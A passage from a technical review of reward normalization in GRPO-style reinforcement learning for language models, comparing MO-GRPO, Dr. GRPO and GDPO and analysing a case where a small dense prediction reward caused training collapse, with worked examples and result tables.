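MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two rewards are both important and conflict. But designers usually train a model to change it, and one who cared more about quality than length might well prefer the GRPO result. The experiment had no independent judge, so we can't tell from it which answers were better.

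The method's code may explain why so little changed. It divides the sum of two normalized rewards by √2, which gives the advantages a standard deviation of √(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the rewards. At a correlation of −0.9, this is 0.32. GRPO instead rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, regardless of how strongly the rewards conflict.

A similar difference in scale may explain Dr. GRPO's uneven results. In theory it balances the rewards the same way as GRPO, yet it exploited readability less than GRPO in Japanese and the reward model more than GRPO here. The translation experiments combined the rewards with a fixed penalty for drifting away from the original model. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the total reward's standard deviation. This makes the rewards weaker relative to such a penalty if the standard deviation is below 1, as is likely for two scores between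 0 and 1, and stronger if it is above 1, as it may be for RM-Mistral-7B. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Is equal influence the right goal?

Adding the rewards first is correct if the designer means the weights to apply to the raw rewards, as Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Normalizing each reward separately follows a different objective, in which reward k has a weight of w_k / σ_k.

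Suppose a delivery robot has one reward for avoiding damage to goods and another for saving electricity, both measured in dollars. Within a group, the standard deviation is 50 dollars for the damage reward and 50 cents for the electricity reward. Adding the rewards before normalizing gives a dollar the same weight in both, while normalizing each reward separately gives 50 cents of electricity the same weight as 50 dollars of damage. The larger variance is a problem only when it comes from arbitrary units or noise, as it often does with scores from different reward models.

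Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that treating objectives equally can be wrong when one matters more, such as safety over style, or when one reward model is less reliable. Two of them later proposed adjusting the weights during training according to each objective's progress, in *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*.

Equal influence can still be a sensible default. When Li and colleagues normalized a quality reward and a diversity reward separately and then added them, their model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%, compared with 48.7% using the quality reward alone. Distinct responses rose from 2.08 to 5.23. They did not test an unnormalized sum, so the gains may come from adding the diversity reward rather than from normalizing.

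### Amplified noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise, as Li and colleagues showed for a single dense reward. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a style judge adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the trainer adds the rewards before normalizing, the errors have a correlation of only 0.02 with the advantage, because they are divided by the standard deviation of the total, which is about 0.5. If it normalizes each reward first, as MO-GRPO does, the errors are divided by 0.01 and the correlation is 0.71.

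*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum error variance for the normalized gradient. For a fixed amount of noise, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples it. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same amplification in image generation, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training on open-ended tasks improved faster without division by the standard deviation.

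In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films and considered scoring each film by the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. If only one response in a group names a suggested film, group normalization gives that response the same advantage whether one of 40 users suggested the film or all 40 did, so it amplifies the smaller reward 40 times as much. One run with this averaged reward became unstable after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, so they treat the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. They chose a pass/fail reward because its standard deviation varies by a factor of only 1.51 across groups of eight that contain both passes and failures.

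### Small groups

Both theorems assume infinitely large groups, while the translation experiments used groups of eight. Two rewards still correlate equally with the advantage in any group where both vary, but the divisors computed from a small group are inaccurate.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* shows that the average error of the estimated standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size. For normally distributed rewards and groups of eight, the estimate is on average about 3.5% too low. But in individual groups it typically varies by about a quarter of the true value, so the rate at which MO-GRPO trades one reward against another changes randomly from group to group.

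Groups of two are the extreme case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that normalization then keeps only the sign of the difference between two rewards. If one translation is far more accurate and the other very slightly more readable, the signs cancel and MO-GRPO gives both translations an advantage of zero.

*Quark Medical Alignment* avoids these chance variations by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from a reference set, and keeping them fixed. The trade-off between rewards stays the same for every prompt, but it doesn't adapt as the policy changes. If a reward's standard deviation later halves, its influence also halves.

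## Why can a very small dense reward take over when every attempt fails?

GRPO's group normalization subtracts the mean of the total reward and divides by its standard deviation, however small that is. If every attempt at a prompt fails, the sparse reward is the same for all of them, so subtracting the mean removes it and only the dense reward still varies. GRPO then divides the dense reward by its own standard deviation, which rescales it to a standard deviation of 1 and cancels its coefficient.

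### Four failed attempts

Suppose four attempts fail and earn small dense rewards of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, with the coefficient already included. Their mean is 0.035 and their standard deviation is 0.0112. The table compares this group with one in which the fourth attempt also earns a success reward of 1:

| Attempt | Dense reward | Advantage if all fail | Advantage if the fourth succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
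| 1 | 0.02 | −1.34 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.34 | 1.73 |

When all four attempts fail, a difference of 0.01 in the dense reward changes the advantage by 0.89. When the fourth attempt succeeds, the standard deviation rises to 0.442 and the same difference changes the advantage by 0.023, about 40 times less.

If the designer divides the coefficient by ten, the all-fail group's rewards (now 0.002 to 0.005) and their standard deviation (now 0.00112) both shrink tenfold, so its advantages stay exactly the same. In the group with a success, the effect of the dense differences falls to a tenth. The smaller coefficient weakens the dense reward only where the sparse reward already dominated, and the gap between the dense reward's effects in the two groups grows from 40-fold to almost 400-fold.

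The small constant ε that implementers add to the standard deviation limits this cancellation, but only at much smaller coefficients. With ε at 0.000001, a designer would have to divide the coefficient by about 11,000 to halve the advantages in the all-fail group.

These groups are common when success is rare. In the competition problems example, the model succeeds 5% of the time, so 81% of its groups of four contain no correct answer. If the progress scores vary in all of these groups, the dense reward supplies about 81% of the advantage energy. Its spread in the advantages is then about twice that of the sparse reward, whereas the estimate from w_k σ_k was a tenth. That estimate assumed one divisor per prompt, but in small groups the divisor changes from group to group and is smallest when the sparse reward is absent.

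### The Dark Room experiment

Wang (2026) showed an extreme case of this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories in which an agent acts to minimize surprise: why doesn't the agent stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An attempt could last 50 steps. Success earned 10 points, failure earned nothing, and each invalid action cost 0.1. At every step the model also predicted parts of its next observation, such as its location and whether objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it an accuracy score Φ between 0 and 1. The dense reward was the change in this score:

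r_t = λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

with a coefficient λ of 0.1. Over a whole attempt these changes add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0), so the dense reward could never contribute more than 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

Even so, it destroyed the policy at all three model sizes. These are success rates over 140 games after training:

| Model | Without the prediction reward | With it | First check at 0% success |
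|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.9% | 0.0% | step 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 0.7% | step 85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.0% | 0.0% | step 65 |

The two larger models improved at first, then declined. At the end, all three predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and solved no tasks. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B model and a healthy one for 12 episodes each. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per episode, against 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, against 21%. The collapsed model also made fewer invalid actions (0.5% against 17.3%), so a designer who watched only for formatting errors would have thought it was improving.

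The collapse reinforces itself because staying in a familiar place makes predictions easier and success rarer. Rarer success produces more all-fail groups, where the prediction reward determines the advantages. In a run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from roughly 50–60% to 100%, while in the healthy runs it fell to about 25%.

The study lists 74 training runs, three of which had not finished. Wang registered predictions for the main runs by publishing a digital fingerprint of each prediction before the run ended. Some of these predictions failed. Wang expected weaker models to collapse sooner, but the 8B model collapsed before the 4B one. Larger groups didn't reliably delay the collapse either. Success reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen.

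Most arms had one random seed, all the main comparisons used Qwen3 models, and training ran at a quarter of the usual budget. These limits matter for gaps of five or ten points, but much less for the collapse, which occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the dense reward and the division by a group's standard deviation throughout training.

### When the coefficient cancels

Wang states the cancellation as a proposition. In an all-fail group, the total reward of attempt i is

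R_i = C + λ s_i − p_i

where C is the shared task reward, s_i is the accumulated change in prediction accuracy and p_i is the accumulated penalty for invalid actions. If λσ_s is much larger than both σ_p and ε, the advantage approaches

A_i = (s_i − mean of s) / σ_s

and λ has disappeared. If the penalties dominate instead, the advantage approaches −(p_i − mean of p)/σ_p, which doesn't contain λ either. The coefficient has an effect only when the two spreads are of similar size, or when both are so small that ε matters.

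A sweep over three coefficients agreed with this. All three runs used the 4B model:

| Coefficient λ | Largest advantages in all-fail groups | Success at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |

The sweep shows that a tenfold reduction doesn't prevent the collapse, but it is weaker evidence for the proposition's explanation. At λ = 0.01, the prediction reward's standard deviation across steps can't exceed 0.01. If the model takes invalid actions 17.3% of the time, as the healthy 1.7B model did, the penalty's standard deviation is 0.038. The penalty would then dominate early in training, and the first formula's condition would not hold.

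Wang acknowledges that the sweep can't separate the two terms, and the logs don't record how much each contributed to the spread. The baseline runs provide better evidence, because none of them collapsed even though they had the same penalty and normalization.

### Why the advantages were so large

Four whole attempts could not have produced advantages of ±7. With the sample standard deviation, which Wang's bound uses, the largest possible advantage among n values is (n − 1)/√n, or 1.5 for n = 4. This maximum occurs when all the values but one are equal.

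The training code treated each step as a separate sample, so it computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 4 × 50 = 200. This raises the largest possible advantage to about 14. A single unusual step among 200 can therefore get an advantage nine times as large as a single success among four whole attempts.

When the steps are pooled, the bound on the total reward also doesn't keep the normalized advantages small. Suppose the prediction accuracy alternates between 0.5 and 0.9. The dense rewards then alternate between +0.04 and −0.04, and their running total never exceeds 0.04. If all the failed attempts in the group follow this pattern and make no invalid actions, the standard deviation over the steps is also 0.04, so the normalized advantages alternate between about +1 and −1.

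### Why bounds and potential-based shaping don't help

If success is worth 10 points and the total dense reward is at most 0.1, every successful attempt outscores every failed one. But this bound doesn't limit the dense reward's influence when every attempt in a group fails. The attempts' scores then differ only in their dense reward, and normalization enlarges those differences.

Rewarding the change in a score, as Wang did, resembles *potential-based shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding the change in a "potential" to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential must be a fixed function of the environment's state, and in tasks that end, it must have the same value, usually zero, at the end of every attempt. These added rewards then sum to the same total for every attempt from a given starting point.

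Wang's reward didn't meet these conditions. Φ scored the model's own predictions, so the policy could raise Φ by choosing what to look at. The final accuracy also differed between attempts.

Even if the shaping reward met the conditions, its effect under GRPO would depend on how the trainer normalized rewards. If the trainer normalized the total reward of whole attempts, a proper potential would add the same constant to each attempt in the group. Subtracting the mean would remove that constant, so the shaping would have no effect on training. If the trainer pooled individual steps, the shaping rewards would vary, and dividing by the standard deviation would amplify them. Each step would also be scored on its own reward, so one step would get credit for a rise in potential and a later step would be penalized for the fall, whereas the theorem relies on the two cancelling within one return.

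### Removing one ingredient at a time

The most convincing part of the study is a set of runs that each changed one part of the training. These are the 4B model's results over 140 games:

| Prediction reward | Division by σ | All-fail groups | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | 42.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | Kept | 52.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 40.7% |
| No | No | Kept | 57.9% |

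Setting the trainer to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented it, which supports the claim that they caused most of the damage. The comparison of 52.9% with 57.9% also suggests that the prediction reward didn't help even when it did no harm, though each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, not counting differences between seeds.

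Runs with a learned critic, with a group baseline but no division by the standard deviation, and with a batch-wide standard deviation all avoided the collapse, so comparing attempts within a group did not cause it by itself. Normalizing the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution at 0.1 also prevented the collapse, but the success rates in two runs were only 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the baselines with the same seeds.

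Changing the reward prevented collapse only if the change came early. Reducing λ to zero quickly, while the model was still improving, gave a success rate of 40.1% in the training-time checks, but a slower reduction came too late. In another run, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success had first reached zero, and none of the 11 checks over the next 50 steps found a success. By then every attempt in every group failed, so the task reward gave the model no differences to learn from.

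The rewards don't have to tie exactly for this to happen. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task reward is a matching score between 0 and 1, and strict all-fail groups didn't form. Success still fell from 60.0% to 0.5% with a small catalogue and from 28.5% to 0.5% with a large one. Removing the division restored it to 57.5% with the small catalogue. Wang attributes the drop to task scores varying so little within a group that the prediction reward dominated.

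### Which dense rewards are dangerous?

Wang proposes that a dense reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while it dominates the advantages. A reward that soon becomes the same for every attempt can do little damage, however large it is. The prediction reward kept varying until the model had settled into its fixed routine.

The criterion had mixed results in tests of other dense rewards, all of which included the division by σ. The three baseline runs averaged 44.1% over 140 games.

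- **Self-reported confidence.** The model rated itself highly from the start, so the reward hardly varied. Wang predicted no harm. There was no collapse, and training-time success matched the baseline, but the final evaluation gave 38.6%.
- **Recall of earlier observations.** Wang expected accuracy to reach its ceiling quickly. It rose slowly from 0.65 to 0.95, so the reward kept varying and the criterion would have warned of harm. The final score was 44.3%, level with the baseline.
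- **Gains in prediction accuracy.** This reward would stop varying once predictions were perfect, so Wang predicted that it would be safe. Accuracy stalled at 0.92, the reward kept varying, and success ended at 32.1%.
- **Random noise with the same variance.** Wang predicted a collapse. Success fell to 23.4% in the training-time checks but never stayed at zero.

After the noise result, Wang added the condition that a complete collapse also requires the policy to be able to raise the reward by changing its behaviour. But the recall and accuracy-gain rewards met both conditions without causing a complete collapse. After the accuracy-gain test failed, Wang also changed the criterion from the variance at the end of learning to the variance throughout. The criterion is a sensible warning sign, but it was partly fitted to the results it explains and doesn't yet distinguish a collapse from a modest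 loss.

Whether the dense reward takes over probably also depends on whether some useless behaviour earns the best possible dense reward. An agent can make its observations perfectly predictable by repeating one action, but it can't do the same with random noise. Wang suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

### When outcomes tie, dense rewards can also teach

The same amplification is why a dense reward can help on hard prompts. With only a sparse reward, a group in which every attempt fails gives no learning signal. A dense reward can score the closest failure highest, and normalization makes that difference large enough to change the policy. In the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues, partial credit worked even though most small groups would have contained no correct answer at first.

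Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, set out to use tied groups in this way. Their programs check intermediate work, for example whether the evidence an agent cites really appears in its sources. They combine the resulting process reward P with the outcome reward E as wE + (1 − w)P. If every attempt in a group has the same outcome, the advantage at a given step is

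A_i = (S_i − mean of S) / (σ_S + ε/(1 − w))

where S_i is the process reward that attempt i earns from that step onwards. The weight w survives only next to ε. With σ_S = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001, raising w from 0.5 to 0.99 changes the advantages by about 0.1%. After 50 updates on outcomes alone, Xu and colleagues drew w at random for each group, but in tied groups the draw made almost no difference.

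The formula also applies when every attempt succeeds. Process rewards can then favour the better-supported answers, which Xu and colleagues call "last-mile refinement", but they can also make some correct answers less likely. If four correct attempts had the dense rewards from the example above, the lowest-scoring attempt would get an advantage of −1.34 for a shortfall of 0.03.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the Qwen3.5-4B model scored as follows:

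| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.78% |
| Process reward alone, using the known evidence | 47.27% |
| Outcome reward alone | 57.73% |
| Outcome plus a language model's judgement of the steps | 58.28% |
| Outcome plus automatic checks | 60.18% |
| Outcome plus process reward, using the known evidence | 61.40% |

The process reward was nearly useless alone but helped when combined with the outcome reward. With the automatic checks, the average over five benchmarks rose from 44.95% to 48.02% for the 4B model and from 51.36% to 53.66% for a 9B one. Some of the differences are tiny in practice, such as the 4B model's gain on the 2025 AIME from 33.33% to 40.00%, which is two more problems out of 30. The settings list a single random seed.

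It isn't clear that tied groups produced the gains, because Xu and colleagues didn't test the process reward in only the tied groups or only the others. The same checks raised HotpotQA accuracy by 2.50 points with PPO, which uses a critic and doesn't compare attempts within a group, and by almost the same amount, 2.45 points, with GRPO. The extra information about intermediate steps may therefore matter more than the way GRPO amplifies it.

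Several differences could explain why these models improved while Wang's collapsed. The 4B model already answered 47% of the HotpotQA questions before training, so groups in which every attempt failed were probably rarer. Xu and colleagues compared at most four values at a time, which caps the advantages at 1.5. Their reward for cited evidence is also harder to earn by doing nothing. A designer can also switch off the dense reward when it can't be trusted.

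### What the extra signal costs

Singh and colleagues asked whether a dense reward is worth the compute it requires. They added it after group normalization, so its coefficient kept its full effect in tied groups. Their experiments therefore test the value of the extra information, not the cancellation.

Computing the dense reward took four sampled continuations from each of five points in an answer, or 160 continuations for a group of eight answers. If every continuation and every original answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one continuation would succeed 80% of the time, while at least one of the eight answers would succeed only 8% of the time. The method gets a signal from many groups that would otherwise tie, largely because it samples more.

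On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with the dense reward was 1.5 points higher than with standard GRPO at an equal number of updates, but 14.3 points lower at an equal number of generated tokens and 7.8 points lower at equal training time. The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so 50 updates with the dense reward took as many tokens as 584 updates with standard GRPO. With one continuation per point, the deficits shrank to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

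Only rewards that need extra sampling add this overhead. Xu and colleagues based their checks only on what the agent had already written or done, but they did not report a comparison at equal training time.

Singh and colleagues also tried to avoid tied groups by choosing prompts with a predicted success rate near 50%. At the standard learning rate, this raised the share of groups with both successes and failures by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting. On their main set of problems, with the same token budget, accuracy rose clearly for Qwen3-0.6B, by 1.7 points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, by 0.8 points, but not for the other four models. The settings where accuracy clearly rose were not those with the largest increase in mixed groups. DAPO's resampling lowered accuracy by 1.8 points in a test on two small Qwen3 models, because the discarded answers counted towards the token budget.

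## Why do different combinations of rewards end up with the same advantage?

GRPO can give the same advantage to a response that earned one reward and to a response that earned two, because normalization can map different combinations of rewards to identical advantages. Liu et al. (ICML 2026) call this *reward collapse* and propose GDPO to fix it.

### Two rewards and two responses

Suppose a prompt has two responses and two pass/fail rewards, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Subtracting the mean leaves two numbers that are equal and opposite. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes their size, so GRPO's advantages are always −0.71 and 0.71 unless the totals are equal. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, as in the paper.)

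| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO before its last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that when the other response in its group earns neither reward, a response should get a larger advantage for earning both rewards than for earning only one. GRPO assigns the same advantage in both cases.

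Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, separates these two cases. But the advantage still depends only on the total, so responses with different rewards but the same total still get the same advantage. Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce as the number of responses or rewards grows. Dropping the division produced only slightly more than GRPO, while GDPO produced many more.

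The two-response example doesn't show this difference, because multiplying the column without the division by 1.41 gives GDPO's column. Three responses wouldn't show it either, because a pass/fail reward has the same standard deviation whether one or two of the three earn it. The methods first differ with four responses, where the standard deviation is 0.433 for one or three successes and 0.5 for two.

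For example, suppose the first of four responses earns only reward 1, the second and third earn only reward 2, and the fourth earns nothing. Without division by the standard deviation, the first three responses all have an advantage of 0.25. Normalizing each reward separately with the population standard deviation and adding the results gives 0.73 to the first response and 0.42 to the second and third.

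### GDPO's three steps

Like MO-GRPO, GDPO first normalizes each reward within the group, which gives an advantage A_k for reward k. It then multiplies each of these by that reward's weight and adds them:

S = Σ w_k A_k

Finally, it normalizes these sums over all the responses in the batch:

A = (S − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)

In Liu and colleagues' published code, switching from GRPO to GDPO takes only a few lines. The GRPO version multiplies the raw rewards by the weights, while the GDPO version applies the weights after group normalization, so normalization can no longer cancel them.

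These are the results for the earlier group of four attempts at a competition problem, with weights of 0.1 for partial progress and 1 for a correct answer:

| Response | Progress, normalized | Correctness, normalized | Weighted sum | GDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.34 | −0.58 | −0.71 | −1.61 | −0.64 |
| B | −0.45 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −1.41 | −0.59 |
| C | 1.34 | −0.58 | −0.44 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
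| D | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 4.02 | 1.73 |

The last step divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch. At a success rate of 5%, about 19% of groups contain both a success and a failure. If progress varies in every group and the two rewards are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is √(0.186 + 0.01) = 0.442. Dividing by it more than doubles every advantage, because most groups contain only the weak progress signal.

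### When GDPO breaks a tie

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from groups in which every response has the same total. Their example has three responses with rewards r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero, but they write that GDPO's would not all be zero.

The first reward normalizes to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and the second to (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). With equal weights, these advantages sum to zero for every response, even though each reward gives non-zero advantages on its own.

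No other group with two pass/fail rewards and equal weights would work either. If every total is 1, each response earns exactly one reward, so r₂ is always 1 − r₁. The normalized values of r₂ are then those of r₁ with the signs reversed, and the two cancel when added. Unequal weights prevent the cancellation, but they also make the totals differ. With weights of 1 and 0.5, for example, the totals are 1, 1 and 0.5, so GRPO also gives the third response a different advantage.

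Three rewards can break such a tie. Suppose two of four responses earn the first reward, another earns the second, and the last earns the third:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Total | GRPO | GDPO before its last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

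Normalizing a pass/fail reward puts successes 1/σ above failures. This gap is 2.00 for the first reward and 2.31 for each of the others, so C and D end up 0.31 higher than A and B.

### Is an equal total a mistake?

One objection is that responses with equal totals are equally good by the designer's own formula. In a summary for the conference, Liu and colleagues compare an accurate but verbose response with a brief but wrong one. If the designer adds accuracy and brevity with equal weights, both responses get the same total, and giving them the same advantage is correct. A designer who cares more about accuracy can give it a weight of 2.

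GDPO breaks ties by giving more weight to the reward with the smaller standard deviation in that group, a rule the designer didn't choose. That could be a hard reward that only one response in eight earned or an easy one that seven in eight earned, since both have the same standard deviation. A larger number of distinct advantages isn't useful in itself, because adding a random number to every reward would also make every advantage distinct.

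*LightningRL* (2026), which trained language models that write several tokens in parallel, finds that per-reward normalization substantially lowers the "Collapse Ratio", the share of response pairs within a group whose advantages are nearly equal. The same caution applies here, because a lower ratio shows that the advantages preserve more differences between responses but doesn't show whether those differences are worth learning from.

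One reply is that designers rarely intend their weights as exact exchange rates. If someone chose weights of 1 and 1 because they are round numbers, a tie between two kinds of response doesn't reflect a considered judgement. The objection also doesn't cover the first example, where the totals differed by 1 in one group and by 2 in another. GRPO discarded a difference that was in the designer's formula, although just dropping the division would have restored it.

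Responses with nearly equal total rewards are a better argument for GDPO. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses graded rewards to train image-captioning models, and it proves that GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on that response's total reward if the other responses stay fixed. In its example, two responses score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), for totals of 1.05 and 1.00. A third response scores either (0.3, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.3). Its total is 1.00 in both cases, so GRPO gives it the same advantage, −0.71.

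The totals differ by only 0.05, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also small, so the advantages come out full-sized. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation, which is between 0.27 and 0.29. Before the batch step, the third response's advantage is −0.09 in the first case and −0.02 in the second. Both are close to zero, as they should be for responses that the designer's formula rates almost equally. Normalizing each reward separately matters most when the rewards conflict, because gains on one then offset losses on the other and the totals end up close together.

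GDPO can still give different combinations of rewards nearly the same advantage. In a large group, where one response hardly affects the standard deviations, this happens whenever two responses have equal values of Σ w_k r_k / σ_k.

### Tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 compared the calls with reference answers. They used groups of four, trained for 100 steps and averaged five runs. The scores are for the third version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use:

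| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without division by the standard deviation, none of the five runs learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the scale of the rewards is a simpler explanation. Suppose one response in four has the right format and all four are equally correct. The well-formatted response has an advantage of 1.73 with the division and 0.75 without it. In another group, all the responses have the same format, but half score −3 for correctness and half score 3. Their advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it.

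Dropping the division therefore makes the format signal about seven times weaker relative to the correctness signal. GRPO's amplification of small differences destroyed the policy in Wang's household tasks, but it probably helped these models learn the format. A designer who drops the division should first put the rewards on comparable scales.

The mathematics experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens, 1 point for each. Training lasted 500 steps with groups of sixteen. These are averages over the five benchmarks in the paper:

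| Model | Untrained accuracy | GRPO accuracy | GDPO accuracy | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

GDPO kept more responses within the length limit in all three models, but only the smallest model gained much accuracy. That model's largest gain was on AIME problems, where it scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Both methods earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, but correctness fell somewhat as they did so. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, while GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. GDPO's lead may therefore depend on training for long enough that GRPO becomes unstable. The paper mentions repeated runs only for tool calling,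 so differences of half a point in mathematics are weak evidence.

The last experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write programs. One reward was the share of tests passed, and another was for short programs that passed every test. A third reward, for code that ran without errors, was present in only half the runs. On average over four benchmarks, the results were:

| Rewards | Method | Tests passed | Too long | Programs with errors |
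|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Three | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO's main gain over GRPO was in tests passed. With three, that lead disappeared, but training with GDPO produced fewer overlong and faulty programs than training with GRPO. If reward collapse were the main problem, one might expect the third reward to increase the lead in tests passed.

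### What other groups found

The tool-calling result has held up best. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5 models with GDPO and GRPO as baselines for their own method. On a newer version of the benchmark, format scores were higher with GDPO than with GRPO, at 97.1% versus 81.0% for the 1.5B model and 96.6% versus 88.8% for the 3B model. The 1.5B model's accuracy was also higher with GDPO, at 50.4% versus 48.5%.

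Almost all of the format gain came from conversations with several turns, where the 1.5B model scored 91.4% with GDPO and 43.2% with GRPO. On single requests, both methods scored above 99%. When Zheng and colleagues added a reward for brief reasoning, the 1.5B model still scored higher on format with GDPO (94.4%) than with GRPO (88.0%).

They also varied the group size while keeping the total at 2,048 responses per step. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently in small groups but reliably in groups of 16 and 32, where the format reward is active more often.

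Their mathematics results are less favourable to GDPO. They used the same length limit and scored the models after 50 steps, counting an answer as a joint success if it was both correct and short enough:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO | Joint success, GRPO | Joint success, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.5% | 44.1% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
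| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.1% | 60.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 60.5% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 58.3% | 57.5% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 56.7% | 56.5% |

GDPO again produced fewer overlong answers, but it was about a point less accurate, and GRPO had more joint successes with every model. After 100 steps, GDPO was worse on both measures for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 61.9% accuracy against GRPO's 63.0% and 1.5% of answers too long against 0.7%. These results suggest that GDPO offers little benefit in short runs on this task, but they don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, whose runs were five times as long and whose largest gain came after GRPO started to deteriorate.

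*CorrGRPO* found the two methods almost level when it trained four code models with seven rewards. Average success rates on four benchmarks were:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% |

The choice of rewards may explain this. Four of the seven formed a chain in which a program had to have valid syntax before it could compile, compile before it could run, and run before it could pass the tests. Two programs therefore can't reach the same total on these four by earning different rewards, so adding the four rewards loses no information.

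Captioning produced the largest difference in GDPO's favour. Ye and colleagues rewarded captions for accuracy, coverage and style. Replacing per-reward normalization with ordinary GRPO lowered the captions' score for correctness and completeness from 52.0 to 38.0, below the untrained model's 43.3. A score based on comparisons with other models' captions fell from −12.0 to −71.8.

Captions in the GRPO run also became less than half as long. The researchers saw a similar drop in length and almost the same correctness score when they kept per-reward normalization but removed the length penalty. The GRPO run may therefore have failed because its captions became short and safe, rather than because GRPO missed fine distinctions between rewards.

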